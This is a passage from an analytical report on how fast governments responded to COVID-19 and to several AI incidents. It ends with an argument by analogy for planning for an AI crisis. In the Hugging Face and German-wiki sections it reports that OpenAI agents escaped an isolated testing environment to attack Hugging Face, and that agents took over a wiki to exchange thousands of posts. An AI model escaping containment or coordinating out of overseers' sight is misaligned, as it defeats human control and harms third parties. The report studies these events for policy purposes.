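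This does not make the index a good predictor of the response lag. A country can be slow to close its schools and still have fewer deaths, because hospitals and testing also save lives. The index measures the tools a government has, and Britain and the United States had excellent scientists and laboratories but failed to bring them together in February 2020.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

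The case histories show that Italy's 38 days and Britain's 52 were different failures needing different remedies, a distinction lost in a regression that compares only the number of days. Wider testing might have saved Italy three weeks, but faster cabinet decisions would not have helped until someone found the virus. In Britain, more testing would have helped, as would a minister asking for a lockdown plan in February.

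Histories like these are much less reliable for finding general causes, because people usually pick countries that did conspicuously well or badly. Chen and Assefa (2021) chose the nine countries in *The heterogeneity of the COVID-19 pandemic and national responses* partly by how heavily COVID-19 had hit them. The six in this section are here for similar reasons. Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand are familiar successes of 2020, and the other three are familiar failures.

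With so few cases, almost anything can look like a cause. Take a trait that half of all countries have, such as a coastline of a certain length. The chance that three successes all have it and three failures all lack it, or the reverse, is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32

Someone who considers 30 unrelated traits has a 61% chance of finding at least one that separates the two groups perfectly. In 2020 commentators suggested many such traits, including being an island, having a woman as leader and remembering SARS.

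A safer method is to choose countries by how quickly they acted before looking at what happened to them. Peru, for example, went into national lockdown on 16 March 2020, ten days after its first case, when it had fewer than 100 confirmed cases. Its response lag was shorter than Italy's, Britain's or New Zealand's, but it had one of the highest death rates in the world. Many Peruvians lived on daily earnings and had no refrigerator, so they had to keep going out to work and to crowded markets. Japan, at the other end of the scale, had a stringency index that never rose above 47 in the first half of 2020, and it had far fewer deaths per person than most of Europe.

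## Estimating what a day of delay cost

Peru had a high death rate despite its early lockdown, but even more people might have died if it had waited, so its case doesn't show that delay was harmless. To measure the effect of delay, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if a government had acted on a different date. Their estimates for a single day of delay range from less than 1% more infections to about 26% more. The highest estimates are based on the assumption that nobody changes their behaviour until the government acts. The lowest come from comparing countries that differed in many ways besides when they acted.

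### The arithmetic of delay

If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

If the restrictions then work as well as they would have earlier, the whole wave and its death toll are larger by that factor.

| Doubling time | One day's delay multiplies infections by | One week's delay multiplies them by | Reduction from acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.26 | 5.0 | 80% |
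| 3.7 days | 1.21 | 3.7 | 73% |
| 4.2 days | 1.18 | 3.2 | 69% |
| 6 days | 1.12 | 2.2 | 55% |

A doubling time of three days is roughly the European average that Pellis and colleagues found. The two middle rows are the limits for Britain in mid-March 2020 from *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was one of the scientists advising the British government. Anyone who still believed the doubling time was six days would have expected a week's delay to roughly double infections, when it was more likely to multiply them by three to five.

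The arithmetic overstates the effect of a delay if growth slows during it. Suppose infections double every three days until alarming news persuades people to stay home more, and every seven days after that. If the news comes three days into a week's delay, infections multiply by 2^(1 + 4/7), or about three, instead of about five.

Imperial College modellers predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown, but the country had fewer than 6,000 (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024, *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*). This is only one forecast for one country, but it suggests that the modellers underestimated how much people would slow the virus without an order to stay at home.

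Growth also slows because the virus reaches people with many contacts first. Suppose each infected person initially infects three others. By Wood and colleagues' formula, an unchecked wave would infect 88% of the population if people varied as little as the British government's models assumed, but only 51% if they varied as much as one study estimated for England and Scotland. But this variation made little difference to the effect of a week's delay in March 2020, when very few people had yet caught the virus.

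### Comparisons between countries

Ma and colleagues compared the date on which a country's stringency index passed 80 with the date on which its daily cases peaked, counting both from the country's first case. After adjusting for region, the highest index the country reached and when it took its first measure, they found that passing 80 one day sooner was associated with a peak 0.65 days sooner (standard error 0.08). When they counted from the first measure instead, the peak came 0.44 days sooner. If cases kept doubling every three days until the peak, a peak 0.65 days earlier would be about 14% lower. However, Ma and colleagues studied only the date of the peak, not its height or the number of deaths.

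Even the link with the date may be an artefact, because both intervals start from the same first case. A country that found its first case early has a long wait until strict measures and a long wait until the peak, whatever the measures achieved. If the dates of the first case, the strict measures and the peak were completely unrelated, a simple regression would still give a slope of

Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(H))

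where F is the date of the first case and H is the date of strict measures. If the dates of strict measures were as spread out as the school closures in Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues' data (a standard deviation of 7.2 days, against 18.1 for first cases), the slope would be 0.86. Ma and colleagues' adjustments should remove part of this effect, but the remainder could still account for most or all of the 0.65. In addition, cases were still rising in much of Africa, South Asia and South America when their data ended on 1 May, so the "peak" in those countries was merely the worst day so far.

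Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021), in *Government responses and COVID-19 deaths*, studied how strict government responses were rather than how fast they came. They followed 113 countries until 11 March 2021 and related the logarithm of daily deaths to the stringency index 28 days earlier. Their model gave each country its own constant, so the estimates come from changes within countries.

| Countries | Wave | Coefficient per index point | 95% confidence interval | Daily deaths with ten more points |
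|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | All | −0.006 | −0.007 to −0.005 | 6% lower |
| 40 with one wave | First | −0.005 | −0.007 to −0.003 | 5% lower |
| 63 with two waves | First | −0.004 | −0.006 to −0.002 | 4% lower |
| | Second | −0.008 | −0.010 to −0.006 | 8% lower |
| 10 with three waves | First | −0.021 | −0.025 to −0.017 | 19% lower |
| | Second | −0.031 | −0.035 to −0.027 | 27% lower |
| | Third | −0.028 | −0.032 to −0.024 | 24% lower |

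(The paper's abstract has reductions of 21% and 28% for the first and third waves in the last group, because it reads logarithms directly as percentages. The confidence intervals beside them, 8% to 16% and 13% to 21%, don't even contain those estimates. The ones above come from the results section.)

On the overall estimate, raising the index from 20 to 80 would cut daily deaths four weeks later by about 30%. That is a small effect for a lockdown, and reverse causation may be one reason. Governments tighten their rules when an epidemic is getting worse, so strict rules tend to coincide with rising deaths and look less effective than they are. The 28-day gap removes only some of this bias. Two other biases make the rules look more effective. Frightened people keep their distance at about the time their government acts, which Hale and colleagues acknowledge they didn't control for, and waves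 eventually recede anyway. Nobody knows which biases are larger, and the 6% can't be converted into a number of deaths per day of delay.

*Investigation of the Importance of Climatic Factors in COVID-19 Worldwide Intensity* (Tzampoglou and Loukidis, 2020) has the same problem with average strictness. Among 101 of the more developed countries, the average stringency index from January to May 2020 had almost no correlation with deaths from March to May. Countries with severe epidemics kept strict rules for longer, which would hide any benefit. Deaths did rise with the delay between the first case and the first measures, and with the delay before governments advised or ordered people to stay at home. Population age and temperature mattered more than either delay.

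#### A regression on 84 countries

*How much does government's short-term response matter for explaining cross-country variation* (2024) compares each government's response with fixed features of its country, such as income and culture. It covers 84 countries and measures delay as the number of days from the first case until a policy score reached 39. That score includes testing, tracing and masks. The outcome is the logarithm of cumulative confirmed cases per million people, up to 20 December 2020.

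According to the paper's text, each day of delay was associated with 0.004% more cases, and a month with 0.12% more. These percentages are almost certainly a hundred times too small, because with a logarithmic outcome, a coefficient of 0.004 means 0.4% a day, or about 13% a month. Adding delay and strictness to the model also raised the share of variation it explained from 53% to 70%, which would be impossible if, as the printed percentages imply, the two together could change a country's cases by only a few percent.

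Before the adjustment for country characteristics, the estimated effect of delay was about ten times larger, at roughly 4% a day. Much of the apparent effect therefore reflects other differences between fast and slow countries. But 0.4% may be too low for the first wave, because the outcome includes cases from months later, when a few days' delay in March mattered much less.

The paper's main result is that government response accounts for about 9% of the variation in cases, slightly less than a country's score for individualism. More than half of the variation reflects only the passage of time, as cases accumulated everywhere. Government response accounts for about a fifth of the variation that the model attributes to differences between countries. Neither share measures how well restrictions worked. If every government had closed its schools on the same day, the timing of closures would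 explain none of the differences between countries, even if the closures had saved millions of lives.

*Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (Hale, 2023), a review by the head of the Oxford tracker, cites a more direct estimate. Piovani and colleagues estimated that, in the first wave, a day's delay in banning mass gatherings raised cumulative deaths by 6.97%, and a day's delay in closing schools raised them by 4.37%. If these effects compound, a week's delay would raise deaths by about 60% and 35%, respectively. Governments often took both steps within days of each other, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

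### A week earlier in England

Models of a single country avoid comparing unlike places, but their results depend heavily on the growth rate they use. *Containing COVID-19* (Koh, Alikhan and colleagues, 2020) cites a model in which China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had acted one week earlier, 86% fewer with two weeks and 95% fewer with three. It also cites an American estimate that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 90% of deaths. The simple formula gives these same reductions for doubling times between 4.2 and 4.9 days, so the estimates are hardly independent evidence for it.

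The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 fewer deaths in England also comes from a model, by Ferguson's team at Imperial College. In the model, acting a week earlier reduces deaths up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, from about 48,000 to 25,000.

The Inquiry's executive summary described this as the effect of locking down on or immediately after 16 March. The scenario was broader, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Ferguson had confirmed that the model started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so people would have been advised to avoid contact from about 9 March. Moving only the lockdown would have replaced a week of voluntary measures with a week of lockdown, and would presumably have saved fewer lives.

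The regulator also objected to the summary's statement that modelling "has established" the reduction. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that this was too definitive and pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He maintained that the Inquiry's finding on timing rested on all its evidence, not on one model.

Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, reject the estimate itself. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports their argument that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that it mixes the effects of legal and voluntary changes. Both points are fair. Their complaint that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study is weaker, because the 48% comes from a 2021 journal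 paper by Knock and colleagues.

Locking down a week earlier could plausibly have cut deaths by 48%, because infections can double more than once in a week at the start of an epidemic. A writer in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that one extra week could nearly halve deaths, and it would be hard to believe if every week of lockdown prevented an equal share of them. The 48% estimate is cautious compared with the simple formula, which gives a reduction of 69% to 73% at Ferguson's doubling time. The estimate may be lower partly because many people died in outbreaks inside hospitals and care homes, which depended less on the date of national restrictions.

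The next table converts the estimates to a common unit, assuming that each day's effect compounds.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one day's delay |
|---|---|
| Three-day doubling time | 26% more infections |
| Ferguson's doubling time for Britain | 18% to 21% more infections |
| American estimate cited by Koh and colleagues | 18% more deaths |
| Chinese model cited by Koh and colleagues | 15% to 17% more cases |
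| Model behind the UK Inquiry's figure | 10% more deaths |
| Piovani and colleagues, gathering bans | 7% more deaths |
| Piovani and colleagues, school closures | 4% more deaths |
| Regression on 84 countries, adjusted | 0.4% more cases |

The lower estimates are lower partly because they cover only one of several measures, or a much longer period. For a country where the virus was spreading freely in March 2020, an increase of 5% to 20% in first-wave deaths for each day of delay seems a reasonable estimate, but no study has established a precise figure.

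### Infections that fell before the lockdown

The most technical challenge to the British estimate concerns when infections began to fall. Wood and colleagues argue that cases and deaths would rise before a lockdown and fall after it even if the lockdown had done nothing, because governments impose such a drastic measure only while an epidemic seems to be growing, and every wave eventually ends. People who died had typically caught the virus more than three weeks earlier, so no one can tell from the death figures on the day of a lockdown whether earlier measures are already working.

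Wood and colleagues worked backwards from daily deaths in England, Scotland and eight other European countries to estimate when the people who died had become infected. Infections peaked at the time of a lockdown in only two instances, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the others, they peaked before a lockdown or began to fall without one. A survey in England asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and their answers suggested a slightly earlier peak than the deaths did.

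Wood and colleagues also reran two Imperial College models, including the one by Knock and colleagues, that had shown infections surging until the eve of Britain's lockdown. Both models had allowed people's contacts to change only in restricted ways around government decisions. When they relaxed this assumption, infections in England peaked before 23 March.

This is good evidence that lockdowns were often unnecessary to bring infections down, but much weaker evidence that delay did little harm. Infections may have peaked early because of measures short of a lockdown, such as the British advice of 16 March, and governments can delay those too. If everything that slowed the virus had happened a week sooner, the wave would still have been much smaller. How much of it the government could have brought forward depends on what people were responding to. Advising them on 9 March would probably have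 saved many lives if they changed their behaviour because of the government's advice, but might have achieved less if they were reacting to pictures from Italian hospitals.

Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns reduced infections further. Sweden had longer waves with several smaller peaks, as did Switzerland when it did not lock down.

### Small average effects and the cost of acting too early

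The same UnHerd writer cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The article also quotes a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that introduced lockdown policies earlier.

Even if the 3% is right, it is an average across lockdowns, many of which began after infections had peaked, so it is weak evidence about the value of acting before infections surge. The result on timing is more relevant, but a comparison by date could easily miss a real benefit, because countries that the virus reached early often locked down on earlier dates and also had more deaths. Hale reaches the opposite conclusion and describes a broad consensus that speed mattered, but his review was not systematic either, and it concentrated on studies that used his own team's data.

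Restrictions also do harm. Hale cites evidence of worse mental health, more domestic violence and lost learning, including among Dutch primary pupils whose schools closed for only eight weeks. Wood and colleagues divided Britain's £1 trillion of borrowing and lost output by 3 million years of life saved. The result was more than ten times the health service's usual threshold of £30,000 per year of life for a new medicine. They concede that some of that economic damage would have happened under any policy. The calculation also covers the entire response, and starting a week earlier would have added only a small part of the cost, or none if it had let the lockdown end sooner.

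Stopping a first wave early may also leave more people to catch the virus in the second. The estimate of 23,000 covers deaths only until July 2020, so we can't tell from it how many of those people would have died the following winter instead. Postponing infections became more valuable once vaccines arrived, but in March 2020 nobody knew when that would be.

A government that closes for an epidemic that never comes pays the cost and gets nothing back. If a week's early closure costs C, and a week's delay in a real epidemic does damage D, acting early is worthwhile when the probability of a real epidemic is greater than

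C / D

If delay would do ten times as much harm as closing, a 10% chance of that harm is enough to justify closing. Ferguson told the Inquiry that nobody in Britain had formally assessed the harm from over-reacting and under-reacting in the first months, so ministers had no estimate of either.

### Moderate measures taken early

Acting early may also allow less strict measures. Suppose hospitals can cope with 2,000 new infections a day, and moderate restrictions halve daily infections every two weeks. A government that introduces them at 1,000 infections a day never exceeds the limit. If it waits 12 days while infections double every three days, it starts at 16,000, and the same restrictions take six weeks to bring infections down to 2,000. A lockdown then seems necessary, because one that halves infections every week would reach that level in three weeks.

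Koh and colleagues argue that this happened in 2020. They compared each country's stringency index seven days after its first case with the highest level it reached by 20 May, leaving out nearly all countries that tested little. Most countries with strict early measures had fewer than 2,000 cases, although Peru, Turkey and Kazakhstan had many more. Hong Kong and Brunei acted early and never needed extreme measures. Within ten days of its first case, Brunei closed schools and mosques, banned mass gatherings and restricted international travel, but businesses stayed open and people could move freely within the country.

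Brunei's early response may owe more to the virus arriving late than to good judgement. It found its first case on 9 March, so the seventh day fell in the middle of the fortnight when governments everywhere were imposing closures. Koh and colleagues also compared total cases without adjusting for population, which makes small countries look better. Hong Kong is a better example, because it found its first case in January, borders mainland China and had only 1,055 cases by 20 May. But it also traced contacts aggressively, and its residents started wearing masks voluntarily, so its low count can't be attributed to moderate closures alone.

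The UK Inquiry found a similar pattern within Britain in autumn 2020. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown. England began with weak restrictions and went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

If moderate measures can be enough, the date of a country's strictest measure is a poor sign of success. Hale cites a study in which restrictions had their strongest effect at an index between 61 and 70, with diminishing returns above that. A lag measured to an index above 80 may therefore end after the most useful decisions. It also doesn't distinguish Brunei from Sweden, because neither index reached 80. They peaked at 63.8 and 58.1 in Koh and colleagues' data, but Brunei had recorded 141 cases by 20 May, while Sweden lost thousands of people in its first wave.

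## Measuring the lag in cross-border AI incidents

Researchers can measure response lags for AI incidents as they did for COVID-19, from a starting event to a policy threshold, but they have to collect the dates themselves. No known tracker scores governments' responses to AI as OxCGRT scored their responses to the virus. The closest substitute is a dated log of individual government actions. Digital Policy Alert's entry *Italy*, for example, describes a measure but doesn't rate how strict it is. The OECD monitors AI incidents, but an entry such as its *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) explains why an event counts as an incident without describing how governments responded.

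Two thresholds are enough to measure the lag in the few cases so far. The lower is any first official step, such as a warning, a request for information or an investigation. The higher is the first order that restricts what the public can use or what a company may do. A ban that applies only to government employees' devices falls between the two.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave the company 20 days to say what personal data it collected and where it stored them (Security Affairs, *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*). DeepSeek replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and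 the same day ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Government | Step | Days since 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | 10 |
| By 1 February | Taiwan | Ban for government agencies | At most 12 |
| 4 February | Australia | Ban on government devices | 15 |
| 6 February | South Korea | Ministries block access on work computers | 17 |
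| 15 February | South Korea | Pause on new downloads | 26 |
| By 27 June | Germany | Data protection official asks Apple and Google to remove the app | At most 158 |

Only Italy and South Korea restricted the general public's access to the app in the first month, and South Korea's measure was mild. People who had already installed the app could keep using it (Fortune, 2025), and the authorities only advised them not to enter personal information. New downloads resumed at the end of April (Insurance Journal, 2026).

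Italy's authority used its power to issue urgent orders under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law (Bird & Bird, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). The GDPR also applies in Germany, where the request to Apple and Google came only in late June (Claims Journal, 2025). The law therefore made a fast response possible but can't explain why Italy acted faster than Germany. Experience may have helped the Italian authority, which had briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

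Luck also shortened Italy's response lag. If DeepSeek had taken its full 20 days to answer, until 17 February, and the authority had waited, the lag would have been at least 28 days, longer than South Korea's.

Italy acted first against DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether anyone followed its example. AFP's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* recounts that Taiwan and Australia restricted government employees instead of the public, and cited national security instead of privacy. The bans on government devices resemble one another much more than they resemble the Italian order. They could have spread from one government to the next, or several security services may have independently reached the same conclusion about a Chinese app in the same week.

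In federal countries, the measured lag depends on which level of government is counted, as it did in the pandemic data. In mid-February 2025 the United States had no federal ban on using DeepSeek on government devices, but GZERO Media listed four states that had banned it on theirs, including Texas, which had acted by 1 February. A tracker that recorded the strictest policy anywhere in the country, as OxCGRT did, would put the American lag to a device ban at no more than 12 days, while a tracker of federal policy would have recorded no ban.

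Sources disagree about dates even for an episode this recent. Fortune (2025) dates Italy's block to 28 January, but that was the day of the request for information. It also places Taiwan's ban in the week of 3 February, while OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) is dated 1 February. A two-day error would change Italy's measured lag by a fifth.

### Grok

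Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users got it to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists official reactions up to 16 January. The table counts from 3 January, the date the paper gives for a Reuters report on a "flood" of such images.

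| Date in 2026 | Government | Step | Days since 3 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France | Ministers refer images to prosecutors and alert the media regulator | −1 |
| 2 or 3 January | India | Formal notice under the Information Technology Act | −1 or 0 |
| 5 January | United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom demands an explanation | 2 |
| 8 January | European Union | Order to X to keep its documents about Grok | 5 |
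| 10 January | Indonesia | Temporary block | 7 |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Temporary block | 8 |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Formal investigation under the Online Safety Act | 9 |
| 14 January | California | Investigation by the attorney general | 11 |
| 15 January | Canada | Wider privacy investigation of X and xAI | 12 |
| 17 February | Ireland | Data protection investigation | 45 |

France has a negative lag because the images were already causing complaints before the Reuters report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said on 14 January that the images had been spreading for two weeks (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026), which suggests they first appeared around 31 December. Counting from that date would add three days to every lag in the table.

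France was first by the lower threshold and Indonesia by the higher one. European regulators quickly asked questions but did not block Grok. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) attribute such differences largely to national law and politics. Britain's Online Safety Act, for instance, let Ofcom threaten a ban or a heavy fine, but Ofcom first had to investigate whether X had broken its legal duties. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access before negotiating. India demanded that X remove the images and report within 72 hours, and was still dissatisfied with the answer on 8 January.

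Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia, and the Philippines blocked it the same month. The quick succession of blocks in three neighbouring countries could reflect policy diffusion. However, Malaysia's regulator had announced an investigation on 3 January, a week before Indonesia acted, so Malaysia might have blocked Grok anyway.

X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement came four days after the first block, but it also followed a week and a half of threats from the governments of much larger markets, so we can't tell from the dates which government's pressure worked. The Herald (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access that month once X had added safeguards and that the Philippines agreed to do the same. Unlike COVID-19, the Grok episode could be resolved by persuading one company to change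 a product, so by that standard it was a cross-border incident but not a cross-border AI crisis.

The Grok incident also has no typical lag. Only three of roughly 190 governments blocked Grok, so the share that had not blocked it stayed far above one half, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate would give no median. Averaging the lags of those three would repeat the mistake of leaving out countries that never reached the threshold. This mistake is easy to make with journalists' lists of reactions, which include only governments that did something.

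### The break-in at Hugging Face

DeepSeek and Grok were public products, so anyone could see what they did, but the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside OpenAI's testing system. The company's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, without identifying whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own.

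| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 to 20 July | 11 |
| Discovery to OpenAI's public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Disclosure to the first known letter from members of Congress | 21 to 31 July | 10 |
| Letter to the first known subpoena, from Alabama | 31 July to 24 August | 24 |
| Subpoena to California's lawsuit | 24 August to 16 November | 84 |
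| Total | | 130 |

Measuring the lag only to the lawsuit would make the official response look much slower than it was. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general demanded transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's subpoena was the first known step that OpenAI was legally obliged to answer (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September.

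The federal government may have acted earlier. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when the FBI learned of it, and the FBI declined to comment. The FBI's lag could be a few days or several weeks. Some lawmakers still lacked basic dates on 10 August, when the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking when the agent had started, when it had reached the internet and when the company had found out.

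Some official steps that came within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July were already scheduled, so they were not responses to it. The EU's AI Office gained its powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models 12 days later, on 2 August, a date that was already fixed (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The White House finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, the deadline in an order the president had signed in June, as Semafor reported. A tracker that recorded the first measure after 21 July would wrongly show a lag of under two weeks for both governments.

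None of the letters, subpoenas and investigations restricted OpenAI. The lawsuit could, because Bonta has asked the court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and take away the profits it made from those practices (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. If no court or government had restricted the company by 5 December, its lag to the higher threshold was censored at 137 days after the disclosure.

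A long lag here does not necessarily mean that governments were indecisive. The attack was over before OpenAI or any government knew who was behind it, so there was nothing left to block. Grok, by contrast, was still producing images when Indonesia blocked it. OpenAI had also deactivated the unreleased model involved by 28 July, and in August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A government that judged these self-imposed restrictions adequate would have had less reason to issue an order.

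Private researchers published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure and about a month before California served its subpoena. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They depended on OpenAI for access, but a government with a subpoena would not.

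### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

The attacks of autumn 2026 have no single starting event. Many groups began using similar tools at different times, and the authorities worked out the dates afterwards. One of the tools is Artex, an open-source AI program that tests a network's security by trying to break into it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI will transform cyberattacks within months |
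| July | Artex's developers release it |
| August at the latest | Attackers begin to misuse Artex |
| October | Attackers break into European Commission systems, reportedly with Artex |
| 3 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about Artex |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
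| 30 November | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issues guidance on the whole class of tools |
| 5 December | The FBI warns of campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October |

Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports an FBI warning of 5 December. Using that warning as the response gives a lag of 35 to 65 days, depending on when in October the campaigns began. But ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes an earlier FBI alert, issued on 13 November, that dates the misuse of Artex to at least August. The lag is then 74 to 104 days if the misuse began in August, and more if it began in July. The earlier alert makes the lag longer because it moves the starting event back further than it moves the response.

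The British dates suggest that detection took longer than the first reaction, as in Italy in February 2020. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in software flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said there had been a marked rise since September (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That warning came 55 to 84 days after the rise began. If the agency had seen no rise by 3 November, at least 34 of those days passed before it noticed one, and it then took at most 21 to tell the public.

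By the lower threshold, however, governments were early. The Five Eyes alert came before anyone is known to have misused Artex. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies on 2 June to strengthen their defences, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. As with COVID-19, it is hard to predict from such early steps when governments will do anything disruptive.

The warnings of November and December were advice, equivalent to level 1 on most OxCGRT scales. They may still have been useful, because the NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and a network's owner can adopt good practice without waiting for a law. But nobody was obliged to, and the dates of the warnings don't show when organisations improved their defences.

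It is also unclear what a restriction could have achieved. Artex disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. A search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the program, and 90% of them first appeared after its removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, and the count doesn't establish how many there would have been without the removal. But it suggests that once people have copies of an open-source tool, it keeps spreading even after the original is removed.

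### Why these lags look shorter than the pandemic's

The first restriction came after ten days for DeepSeek and seven for Grok. Among countries whose COVID-19 stringency index rose above 80, the median country took 20 days from its first case to pass that level. These figures don't show that governments have become faster, because the AI figures are for the quickest government in each episode and the pandemic figure is for a typical one. Some governments closed their schools before their first COVID-19 case.

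Closing schools also disrupts people's lives much more than blocking a chatbot, because users can switch to another chatbot, while children who can't go to school need someone to look after them. How quickly a government blocks an app is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would cut off an AI system that hospitals and banks rely on.

Finally, these four episodes are among the most publicised. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents". Many of those 80 might have drawn no official reaction, and would count as censored in a full sample. Four well-known episodes, none of which caused mass harm, can show how to measure the lag but not how long it usually is.

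### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents, which could shorten the time before officials find out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets limits of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

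The next table applies these limits to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The table is only an illustration, because New York's rule was not yet in force and the break-in may not meet every law's definition of a reportable incident.

| Rule | Limit | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
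| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August |
| EU code of practice, other serious harm | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates, so a tighter deadline would have saved no time. Better monitoring inside the company would have, because the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took 11 days to discover this one. The first known subpoena came 34 days after the disclosure, although officials could read about the break-in in the news.

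A deadline might have made more difference in an earlier case. In spring 2026 OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either of the code's limits applied. The EU's reporting duty also covers only models that a company has put on the market. OpenAI has said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and it is not known whether the models behind the wiki agents had been released.

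Since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't calculate the delay or judge whether it was undue.

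## Using the COVID-19 lag to plan for a cross-border AI crisis

Governments have handled too few AI incidents to show how they would respond to a large one, so people who plan for AI emergencies borrow from other fields. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early American proposal, drew on planning for pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks. In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) concluded from COVID-19 that responders to a huge cyberattack need to know their roles beforehand.

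Applied to the response lag, the argument from analogy goes like this:

1. In early 2020 most governments had weeks of warning but waited until mid-March to impose strict measures.
2. They waited because the early signs were ambiguous, the measures were costly, the disaster was not yet visible at home, and other governments were waiting too.
3. A cross-border AI crisis would put governments in the same position.
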